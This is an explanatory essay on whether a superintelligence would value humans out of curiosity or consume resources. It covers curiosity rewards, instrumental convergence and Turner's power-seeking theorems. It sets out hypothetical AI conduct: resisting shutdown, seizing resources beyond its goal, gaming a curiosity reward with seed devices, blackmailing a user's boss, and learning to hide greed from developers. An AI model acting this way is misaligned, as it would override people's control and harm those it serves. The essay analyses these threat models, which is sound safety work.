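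Whenever the agent finds a way to describe its past observations in fewer bits, it gets a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r_{int}(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\,h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\,h(\le t+1)\big)$$

Here h(≤t+1) is everything the agent has observed up to time t+1, p(t) is its old model and p(t+1) is its new one. C is the number of bits needed to describe the observations with a given model. Both models describe the same observations, so the agent gets a reward only for improving its model, not just for collecting more data.

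Suppose the agent watches 1,000 ants reach a fork in a trail and records which way each one turns. At first it sees no pattern and uses one bit for each ant, or 1,000 bits in all. Then it notices that 900 of the ants turned left. A code that uses this fact needs about 0.47 bits per ant, or 469 bits, and writing down the rule might take another 31. The description has shrunk from 1,000 bits to 500, so the reward is 500. Next the agent notices that ants 401 to 500 turned right and all the rest turned left. It can now write the whole record in perhaps 50 bits, so the reward is another 450.

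After that, the agent can gain at most 50 more bits from these ants, however long it studies the record. If the next thousand ants also turn left, the agent will gain almost nothing from them, because it can already describe them very briefly.

Schmidhuber gives two extreme cases of boredom. An agent in a dark room can soon predict everything it will see, so it has nothing left to learn. An agent watching random static can never learn to predict it, so it makes no progress either. His first design, from 1990, rewarded the agent for making wrong predictions, but he realised that this could leave it stuck watching static. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. The reward therefore comes from things the agent doesn't yet understand but can learn to, and it stops when the agent stops learning. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention,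 Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), an earlier paper by Schmidhuber, likewise calls known beauty "boring".

Schmidhuber accepts that AIs' curiosity about humans may not last. In a 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he predicted that some AIs would stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", while most would turn to the opportunities in space. In an interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he expected superintelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another. Teslarati, a news site, quotes him as saying that he tried to calm Musk's fears by telling him that machines would "lose interest in humans" at some point.

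Musk hopes that people will be safe because machines find them interesting. Schmidhuber tried to reassure him by saying that machines will soon lose interest in people, but that would keep people safe only if the machines didn't want anything people use. Schmidhuber doesn't claim that anyone can guarantee a good outcome, and in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he said that all attempts to make sure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed".

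Musk could reply that people, unlike the ants at the fork, keep changing. They write new songs and prove new theorems, so there may always be something left to learn about them. This seems right, so the reward from watching people might never fall to zero. But Schmidhuber's agent also moves on from a subject when it could learn about something else with less effort. People would keep its attention only if they remained a better source of discoveries than anything else it could study or build.

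### A cheaper source of surprises

At a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky told Schmidhuber about a device that such an agent could build. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another part of the online material for their book. The device uses a short secret number, called a seed, to generate a long stream of data that looks random. The agent records the stream but can't find any pattern in it. Then the device reveals the seed.

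Suppose the stream is a million bits long. Once the agent has the seed, it can replace the stream with the seed and a short program for generating the rest, which together might take 1,000 bits. Its reward is 999,000 bits, compared with 950 for working out what the ants were doing. Then the device picks a new seed and starts again. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could do this thousands or millions of times more often than it could make discoveries by keeping people alive and talking to them.

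Most people would find this a hollow way to spend eternity. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but an agent that wants only compression progress has no reason to avoid it. They think people who expect such an agent to be good company have noticed that art and science would give it some of what it wants, but have never asked how it could get more.

They say Schmidhuber made this mistake by arguing that AI would be fascinated by humans and protective of them by default. That is hard to reconcile with his remarks about machines losing interest. The seed device is still a very good objection to using this formula as a powerful machine's only goal.

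This objection is less damaging to curiosity in general, because the formula leaves out something people want from a discovery. Newton's law explains apples, tides and planets, but a seed explains one stream of data and is useless for the next. An engineer could try to reward only discoveries that help to explain other things. Schmidhuber's 1991 system came a little closer to this, since its reward depended on lasting changes to the part that made predictions, and learning a seed might not change that part much. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would give an extremely high score to something humans find very boring, and engineers would have to think of all these loopholes before a superintelligence did.

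### What a curious mind might do with people

Even if a superintelligence found people more interesting than anything else around, its curiosity might harm them. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

Musk wants a future of plenty for everyone, but a curious AI might be just as interested in watching people suffer. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half miserable as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them. Even if it started by studying human happiness, it would eventually learn what it wanted to know. Alexander mentions scientists who set up colonies of extremely happy rats, saw what happened, and went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He suggests that after a thousand years of happy humans, an AI might like to replace them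 with intelligent lizards.

A superintelligence might also find that living people are an inefficient way to learn about people. Alexander imagines it dissecting a few thousand of them to learn the basic principles and then running simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, if crude ones needed fewer resources and the AI could learn enough from them. Biologists have had difficulty simulating a worm with 302 neurons, which suggests that living people might stay useful for quite a while. But that is a reason to keep only some people, possibly not very many. A pollster can estimate the share of a country that holds some opinion to within about 3 percentage points by asking 1,000 people at random, and it makes almost no difference whether the country has ten million inhabitants or a billion. An AI that wanted to see how whole societies develop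 would need more than 1,000 people, but it might not need all eight billion.

It is possible to be interested in a kind of being without caring about its members. John James Audubon, who painted the birds of North America meticulously, shot hundreds of birds so that he could pose them. He was fascinated by the species, and killing one heron made very little difference to what he could learn about herons. Someone who cared about that heron would have let it go even if it had been a perfect specimen. Universities have committees that can stop experiments on animals, and they would hardly need them if scientists' curiosity were enough to protect the animals.

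Some kinds of curiosity give the observer a reason to leave its subjects alone. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live when nobody disturbs them has to avoid disturbing them. Musk seems to mean something like this when he talks about an AI that wants to see how humanity develops, and it is probably the best version of his argument. An AI with this kind of curiosity would not keep people in tanks or run controlled experiments on them. But it might also decline to help them, as a film crew that wants to record natural behaviour may let a lion catch a gazelle. It could watch a plague spread through a city with great interest and do nothing to stop it.

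Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Developers can reward a system whenever it does something that looks curious, but many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might really want to know where every atom in the solar system is, which would be easier if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would make the world more complicated.

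He accepts that this problem affects every AI company, whatever goal it picks, but he thinks Musk's plan makes mistakes harder to correct. If an AI follows orders, its owner can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. An AI whose only goal is to satisfy its curiosity would have no reason to obey the order to stop.

### Whether a superintelligence would be curious at all

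All of this assumes that the superintelligence wants knowledge for its own sake. Any capable mind has to learn a lot about the world, but it may want knowledge only as a means to something else. Economists and decision theorists have a measure for this second kind of interest. The value of information is the expected gain, measured by an agent's own goals, from learning something before it acts:

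$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

In this formula, a is an action the agent could take, s is what it might learn before acting, and U is how well the outcome serves its goals. The first term is how well the agent can expect to do if it learns s and then chooses, and the second is how well it can expect to do if it chooses now.

Suppose a machine is mining titanium and has time to dig at only one of two sites. Site A will certainly yield 100 tonnes. Site B has a 30 per cent chance of yielding 250 tonnes and a 70 per cent chance of yielding only 20, for an expected yield of 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 20 = 89 tonnes. If the machine has to choose now, it should dig at A and get 100 tonnes. If it can first find out for certain whether B is rich, it can dig at B if so and at A if not, which raises its expected yield to 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 ×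 100 = 145 tonnes. The information is worth 45 tonnes, so the machine should survey B first if doing so takes less than 45 tonnes' worth of resources.

Suppose there is an ant nest on site B. Finding out how the ants feed their young won't affect where the machine digs, so this knowledge is worth nothing to it, just as it was worth nothing to the builder laying a car park. But the ants might bring up grains of soil from deep underground that show whether the site is rich. Studying the nest would then be worth up to 45 tonnes, and the machine might study it very closely. If it found titanium in the grains, it would dig straight through the nest.

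Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* that calculations like this can do everything useful that the feeling of curiosity does for humans. One objection is that people often can't tell in advance what will be useful. Someone might dig up an odd patch of earth for no reason and find buried treasure, while a machine that needed a reason would walk past. They reply that the urge to investigate odd patches exists because looking into odd things was useful often enough in the past. A machine could notice the same pattern and adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange squawking noises and checking patches of earth when that takes little effort. It could then adjust the policy as it saw what worked.

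Evolution adjusts much more slowly, and human curiosity isn't very well aimed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of lightning, which people were long happy to explain by saying that Thor was angry. Students who learn how it actually works are often bored by the mathematics, although it is far more useful. A machine that already investigated whatever was worth investigating would gain nothing by learning to enjoy it. They compare this to offering a person a drug that makes opening car doors delightful, which wouldn't help the person buy groceries and might leave them opening and closing the door all day.

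A machine of this kind also stops exploring at some point. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and the resources of a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe without repeating itself, and it would look very open-minded. Once it expected almost no improvement from further recipes, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

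The argument makes it hard to believe that a superintelligence must want knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by pure calculation. That is a prediction about what engineers will build and what training will produce, and it is much easier to dispute.

### Curiosity as one value among many

One reason to doubt the prediction is that working out the value of information takes time. To use the formula exactly, a mind has to consider everything it might learn and the best thing to do in each case. For an odd patch of earth, it would often be quicker to dig. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about machines in general. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power would discover for itself when exploring was worthwhile. A real one can do only so many calculations per second, and it may have to go a long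 time without any reward from outside. He argues that engineers should therefore build curiosity in from the start, and he cites experiments of his in which a curiosity reward helped a system to collect other rewards faster. (He deliberately sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".)

Training might also produce curiosity without anyone planning it. Evolution favoured animals that left more descendants, and one result was people who read about dinosaurs for fun, even though they have no practical use for what they learn. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that language models may likewise come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts about what to investigate.

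They suggest that an AI with such a drive might later replace it with something more efficient. This makes sense if the drive is only a means to other goals. But if the AI wanted knowledge for its own sake, it would have the same reason to keep its curiosity as the cube-maker has to keep wanting cubes.

Curiosity of this kind would probably come mixed with other values, and that makes the seed device less of a threat. People who love finding things out don't buy random number generators and stacks of sealed envelopes with the seeds inside. They want to learn about many different things, and they soon tire of any one of them. As a rough illustration, suppose that a mind's satisfaction from a subject is the square root of the number of bits it has learned about it. A million bits from seed devices would give it a satisfaction of 1,000. If it learned 10,000 bits about each of 100 subjects instead,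 it would get 100 from each and 10,000 in total. People and ants might well be among those subjects. This works only if the mind counts all seed devices as one subject, as a human would. If each new seed counted as a new subject, the mind would again get more satisfaction from the devices.

A curious superintelligence might keep some people alive for a very long time, but how it treated them would depend mostly on what else it valued. If it disliked causing pain even slightly, it would have a reason to watch people from a distance when it could learn as much that way as by dissecting them. If it valued only knowledge and titanium, a wide range of interests would just lead it to try more kinds of experiments on them.

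Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that any curiosity an AI developed would differ from human curiosity because it would come from different experiences. For example, an AI that had spent most of its training looking for bugs in code might be fascinated by people's software but have little interest in the people who wrote it.

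## Whether the urge to take resources comes from life or from having goals

An AI that found people boring might still leave them alone if it had no use for anything they needed. Bacteria have a use for nearly everything they can digest. Some people think bacteria are this way because they are alive, and that a machine would be different.

### How bacteria grow

In a warm, rich broth, a bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* can divide about once every 20 minutes. A cell weighs roughly 10<sup>-12</sup> grams and the Earth about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> grams. If one cell and all its descendants kept dividing at this rate, the number of doublings they would need to match the Earth's mass is

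$$n = \log_2\frac{6\times 10^{27}}{10^{-12}} \approx 132$$

If a cell and its descendants divided every 20 minutes, the descendants would weigh as much as a planet after 132 doublings, or 44 hours.

This never happens, because the cells run out of food. If a flask holds enough sugar to make one gram of bacteria, the descendants of a single cell will use it up after about 40 doublings, or a little over 13 hours. Twice as much sugar would last only 20 minutes longer. The cells' own waste may stop their growth sooner.

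Many bacteria also slow down before they have eaten everything. When food is short, *Bacillus subtilis* can form a spore, which doesn't grow and can survive for years. Other species use quorum sensing, in which each cell releases a signalling molecule and changes its behaviour once enough of the molecule builds up nearby. In some species, crowded cells respond by slowing their metabolism.

None of this takes foresight. Bacteria grow, and sometimes stop growing, because natural selection favoured cells that did. If a mutant divides every 19 minutes instead of every 20, and both kinds of cell stay well fed, then after a day the mutant will have about 14 times as many descendants as an ordinary cell. The ability to form spores spread for a similar reason, because cells that could wait out a famine left more descendants than cells that couldn't.

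### The case that machines lack the urge

Heylighen thinks the urge to take resources comes from a problem that living things have and computers don't. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, so it dies if it stops taking in food and getting rid of waste. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find a water hole, unlike a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it dries up. Organisms also had to compete for resources, and selection favoured those that took as much as they could and kept it from rivals.

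An AI program doesn't rebuild itself. Data centre staff look after the electricity and cooling, and Heylighen says that if the electricity failed, the AI would stop without trying to get it back. He accepts that AI systems also go through a kind of selection, but people select them for being useful, which he expects to make them too eager to please rather than hungry for power. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, likewise says that computers don't mind being switched off.

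Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, compares intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. LeCun and Zador suggest that people connect intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. Female Asian elephants are also very intelligent, but they live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The argument makes a fair point about dominance, but it doesn't show that intelligent animals take less, since even an elephant that doesn't dominate others eats more than 100 kilograms of plants a day.

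Pinker (2015) makes much the same argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, where he complains that stories about AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from a book he published in 2018, he adds amassing resources to the goals that evolution happened to give humans along with reasoning. He thinks a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. He also says that nobody worries about jet planes seizing cattle, even though they fly better than eagles.

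People have built runways over a good deal of wildlife habitat because they wanted to travel, and jet planes need runways. This didn't require the planes to hunt or to have an appetite for land.

### Taking things without an appetite for them

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2013) develops the example in *Rational agents have universal drives*, where the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It isn't alive and nobody has given it a survival instinct. But it needs computers to run on, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into other people's computers and robbing banks would help it win. It would also try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it couldn't win games while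 unplugged.

The argument applies to systems that can plan actions in the wider world, not to ordinary chess programs, which consider only moves on a board. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge, and people can act without feeling one, as when they fill in a tax return.

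Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a more careful statement of the same idea. It holds that achieving certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists in the future can go on working towards its goal.
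- Goal-content integrity: like the machine that makes titanium cubes, an agent has a reason to keep its present goals.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: with better technology, an agent can get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- Resource acquisition: with more matter and energy, an agent can build and do more.

Each of these has exceptions. For example, Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain.

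A superintelligence's drive to acquire resources is the one that matters most to simpler beings, since they are made of resources and live on them. People often gather far more than they need, but Bostrom points out that they do much of this for social reasons, such as gaining status or attracting a mate. A superintelligence with no rivals and nobody to impress might therefore seem likely to settle for enough computing power to run its own mind.

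He gives two reasons to doubt this. First, with advanced technology, a superintelligence could turn almost any matter and energy into something useful to it, such as faster computers, backup systems or stronger defences, and these could easily require more than one planet's material. Second, it could get more resources with very little effort. It could launch a single spacecraft that built copies of itself wherever it landed, and the copies could gradually spread through much of the observable universe. With so little effort needed, even resources of very little use would be worth collecting.

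Omohundro adds that an agent benefits from getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and nobody else can get them first. If someone already has them, the agent might trade for them, steal them or kill the owner. He also expects such a system to be extremely efficient, and to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count. This would not necessarily leave more for anyone else, since a paperclip maximiser that learned to make each clip with half the steel would make twice as many clips.

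Acquiring more resources doesn't always help an agent. Bostrom says that an agent without easy ways of getting or using more may do better with what it has. He adds that if an agent starts late, equally powerful rivals may have already taken everything within reach.

### Where three goals stop

Imagine three machines. The first is trying to prove a theorem, the second to cure a disease, and the third to make as many paperclips as possible. Each can replace a farm with a building full of the equipment it needs. Suppose each building gives the first machine an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a proof within a year, lets the second cure a million of the 10 million people who have the disease, and lets the third make a billion paperclips.

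| Goal | Gain from 1st building | Gain from 2nd | Gain from 11th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove one theorem within a year | 50 percentage points | 25 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Cure 10 million patients | 1 million patients | 1 million patients | Nothing |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | 1 billion clips | 1 billion clips | 1 billion clips |

The medical machine has no use for an eleventh building, because ten are enough to cure everyone, but for the paperclip machine the eleventh is as useful as the first. With ten buildings, the theorem machine has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and each extra building raises that chance slightly until the machine finds its proof. If it didn't know whether a proof existed, it might never stop seeking more buildings. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about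 prime numbers, might turn the whole Earth into computers.

How many resources a machine would seek depends more on its exact goal than on what the goal is about. A machine with the goal of proving as many theorems as possible could always use more, just like the paperclip maximiser, while one with the goal of making 500 paperclips for an office would need very little. If the medical machine had to make sure that nobody ever caught the disease again, it would have to keep monitoring for as long as people existed. Even a machine that needed only ten farms could still take them from their owners, unless it also cared about farmers.

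### Why a limited goal can still be hungry

Engineers may not be able to prevent unlimited acquisition just by giving machines goals with an end. In a note to his paper, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it is 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification. Another inspection would make it 99.99 per cent sure, and one more would make it 99.999 per cent sure. Each inspection adds only a tenth as much certainty as the one before, but if the agent cares about nothing else, a tiny gain is better than none. So it keeps inspecting, and keeps acquiring resources for further inspections.

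An engineer could make the machine apply a penalty for each inspection. If the penalty were equivalent to 0.01 percentage points of confidence, the machine would carry out the first inspection, which gains 0.09 points, and skip the second, which gains 0.009. But the engineer would have to think of everything the penalty should cover. A machine penalized only for the electricity it used might still drain a lake to look for a dropped paperclip.

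The engineer could instead tell the machine to accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. It would then not need endless inspections. However, seizing every steelworks in the world might also give a 99 per cent chance of producing 32 paperclips, and nothing in the goal would make the machine prefer a more modest plan.

Limiting a goal to one place may not help much either. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the universe, both to protect the planet and to run computers that worked out the best way to manage it. Kevin Hand, who works on space exploration at NASA, doubts in *The Superintelligent Loner* (2015) that more resources are always better. He thinks a single star system should eventually provide enough matter and energy for any calculation. He imagines a superintelligence that settles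 alone beside a small, long-lived star and runs simulations. This would spare other star systems, but it might not protect people, because the machine might have started in ours and could stay here.

Impatience seems to be a more effective limit. Suppose a spacecraft takes 1 unit of resources to launch and brings in 1,000 units a century later. An agent that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year values that return at about 370 units today, so it launches the spacecraft. An agent that discounts by 10 per cent a year values it at only 0.07 units, so it doesn't. An agent that cared only about the next hour would hardly build anything, but it could still do a lot of damage in that hour, and it would be useless for curing a disease or for most other jobs people would want a superintelligence to do.

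### Whether real machines would reason this way

Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, calls Omohundro's machine the "Gobbling Psychopath". He objects that it depends on one type of design, in which a machine scores every possible outcome and aims for the highest score. He says nobody has come close to building a general intelligence that way. He proposes a design in which many weak constraints adjust to one another, so that no single goal overrides the rest. He thinks human minds already work like this.

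Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, claimed that the type of design makes no difference. He expects a machine that can improve itself to remove its own inconsistencies, since others could exploit them, and to end up as a consistent maximiser. Bostrom is more doubtful about this pressure to be consistent, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever swindler loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent and saves some effort.

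Loosemore is right that a mind with many goals is less likely to sacrifice everything to one of them. But a mind can want land or energy without maximising anything. A farmer may love her family, enjoy music and dislike cruelty, and still plough a meadow to grow wheat, destroying the home of the beetles that live there.

Pinker calls the paperclip story self-refuting. He argues in Popular Science that an AI clever enough to turn all matter into paperclips would be too clever to misunderstand what people wanted. He also argues that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. But a machine can balance only the goals it has, and Pinker himself holds that goals are separate from intelligence, so an intelligent machine's goals needn't include people's welfare.

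Heylighen doubts that a machine pursuing only one goal could carry out such a plan. To remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to prepare for hurricanes, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other things. Each precaution would create new problems. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but adds rust. He is surely right that nobody can remove every obstacle. But people who can't foresee what will go wrong often save money, because it is useful in most emergencies. A machine that couldn't list all its obstacles would have a similar reason to store energy and materials.

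Heylighen also gives an example of an AI doing harm without wanting anything for itself. A user who is about to lose his job asks for help, and the AI looks for incriminating information that it could use to blackmail the user's boss. Heylighen thinks developers can train systems not to do anything so obviously wrong. If they succeed, the training will have made the system safe, because the lack of a survival instinct wasn't enough to prevent the harm.

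### How intelligence changes consumption

A bacterium and a paperclip maximiser might use up a field's resources for completely different reasons, but the reason would matter very little to anything else living there.

Intelligence could make consumption more thorough. Bacteria in a glass dish eat the sugar but not the dish, because they can't digest glass. An intelligent agent could melt the dish and make something out of it.

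A goal could also make consumption more restrained. Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock grows by 20 per cent a year. A machine that wanted as much fish as possible this week would take them all. If it wanted as much as possible over a century, it could take 200 tonnes a year and keep the stock steady, for a total of 20,000 tonnes. It would protect the lake until the end of the century, then take the remaining 1,000 tonnes. A machine that wanted the titanium under the lake would have no use for the fish, and would drain the lake in the first year.

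### Selection among machines

Even machines that started without any urge to grow could acquire one through natural selection, as bacteria did. Natural selection requires only that things copy themselves or are copied by others, that the copies differ, and that some kinds leave more copies than others. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and among armed forces could meet these conditions and would tend to favour selfish AIs.

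Suppose two versions of an AI assistant are equally useful, but one is slightly better at persuading users to set up more copies. If the number of copies grows by 6 per cent a month for the persuasive version and 5 per cent for the other, the persuasive version will have grown about three times as much after ten years. This can happen even if nobody wants it and neither version starts out with a desire to spread.

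*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replies that selection by people is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders chose docile dogs, and developers can choose AIs with traits they like, even in a competitive market. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs could be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning that the AIs copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

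Domestication can also go wrong when people judge by appearances. Rye was originally a weed in wheat fields. Farmers pulled up the plants that looked least like wheat, so over many generations rye came to look more like wheat. Developers who got rid of every AI that seemed greedy might similarly end up with AIs that were good at not seeming greedy.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose work Quillette discusses in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), think that AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it reached the human level. Bacteria make this plausible, because selection made them very good at using up resources without giving them any intelligence.

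## What the formal work on instrumental convergence proves

The claim that machines with very different goals would all seek resources runs together several ideas. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three:

- The usefulness claim: resources, power and similar things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for many goals and in many situations.
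- The pursuit claim: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- The disempowerment claim: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek control over the whole world, and he thinks this is partly because most find the idea unappealing. So the usefulness claim can be true of someone even when the disempowerment claim is false.

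Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather use his time for other things and would probably fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would find such things much easier. He answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about its desires. That seems right about time and effort, but a superintelligence would also be less likely to fail, whatever it wanted.

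### A corridor with six endings

The best-known formal result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Each state gives it a numerical reward, and each action determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. The agent may discount later rewards, counting a reward one step away γ times as much as a reward now, with γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask what someone who knows the layout of the states but not the rewards can expect an optimal policy to do.

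Suppose an agent stands in a corridor and has three options. It can shut itself down, which is one end state. It can also enter a small room and settle permanently in one of two end states, or enter a large room and settle permanently in one of three. Each of the six end states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. It will head for the end state with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of the six.

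The agent therefore avoids shutdown five times out of six, although nobody designed it to do so.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here s is the state, R(s) is its reward, and V*<sub>R</sub>(s,γ) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total over future steps into an average per step, so the value doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

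In the corridor, the power of each option is the reward the agent can expect from the best end state it leads to. A single random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, the higher of two averages 2/3, and the highest of three averages 3/4.

| Option | End states | Chance of containing the best | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Small room | 2 | 2/6 | 2/3 |
| Large room | 3 | 3/6 | 3/4 |

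The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Suppose the rewards for the six end states are the numbers 1 to 6, and shutdown has the 6. An agent with these rewards will shut itself down. But there are 720 ways to distribute the same numbers among the end states, and only 120 of them assign the 6 to shutdown. The 6 is in the small room in 240 of them and in the large room in 360.

In the general proof, if a distribution of rewards makes shutdown the best option, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one particular end state in the large room makes the large room the best option. Each distribution that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours the large room, so at least as many favour the large room as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove this for any two options where one offers a copy of everything the other offers, with different labels on the states, provided the layout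 meets some further conditions. They conclude that keeping options open is optimal for most permutations of the rewards.

One example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while going right keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it better to stay alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

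Calling this a drive to survive may be misleading. The same theorem implies that a robot free to wander around a room will usually not end up standing forever on any particular spot. This requires no aversion to that spot, only that there are many others where the robot could end up.

The best choice can also be the option with less power. Suppose one junction leads to three end states, and a short cut leads directly to only two of them. The junction has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but if the agent dislikes delay and the best end state is one of those two, it should take the short cut. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the less powerful option is optimal for two thirds of random rewards. They also point out that, under their definition, an agent's power includes everything the best possible policy could achieve. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but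 we wouldn't normally say you have the power to win the lottery. For agents that don't know the best policy, they offer a second definition based on the best policy the agent knows about.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) states that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". The theorems cover optimal behaviour in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Real systems rarely behave optimally, and they usually observe only part of their environment. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a version of the same work and a chapter extending the theory to learned behaviour. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also showed in 2022 that a broad class of decision-makers tends to seek power if changing their settings can redirect them from one goal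 to another.

### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics. His first objection, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorem is most naturally read as evidence that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. This would matter a great deal if such an agent existed, but it doesn't show that many agents would try to disempower anyone.

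Turner and colleagues suggest that agents that care about the distant future would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but they call this a conjecture. Thorstad considers two arguments for it. The first is that an agent would have to take as many resources as possible to keep its options open. But getting rid of humans might also close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The second is that agents would seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense. But power in this sense only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent might seek it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

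A defender can correctly answer that resisting shutdown already takes power from people, because an off switch gives them some control. But losing an off switch is far from losing everything. The objection counts most against people who cite the theorem as proof of a coming takeover.

An older model, from *Formalizing convergent instrumental goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2015), deals with resources directly. As Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, it divides the agent's world into separate regions. The agent allocates resources among the regions, which determines what it has at the next step. The argument's central step is that an agent gains by stripping any region it doesn't care about, as long as it can take out more than it puts in. If stripping a meadow takes 2 units of energy and yields 10, the agent has 8 more units to use elsewhere. An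 agent that cared about the meadow more than about anything it could do with those 8 units would leave it alone.

This result comes closer to the disempowerment claim than Turner and colleagues' theorem does, because the region could be the Earth. But it assumes that the agent doesn't care about the region and can always use more resources. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would care about simpler beings would reject the first assumption. Tarsney adds that results that depend on such specific rules give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

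Thorstad's second objection is that the danger in Turner and colleagues' model would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely among its states but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland in the corridor has 95 places where the agent can settle, and the two rooms still have five between them. There is then a 95 per cent chance that the best of the 100 is in Dreamland.

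If this result is right, telling machines about Dreamland would be a simple safety measure. One objection, with which Thorstad has some sympathy, is that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and would value them about equally. But if adding states to Dreamland makes no real difference, then it shouldn't matter much that shutdown is only one state, and the original argument depended on counting states.

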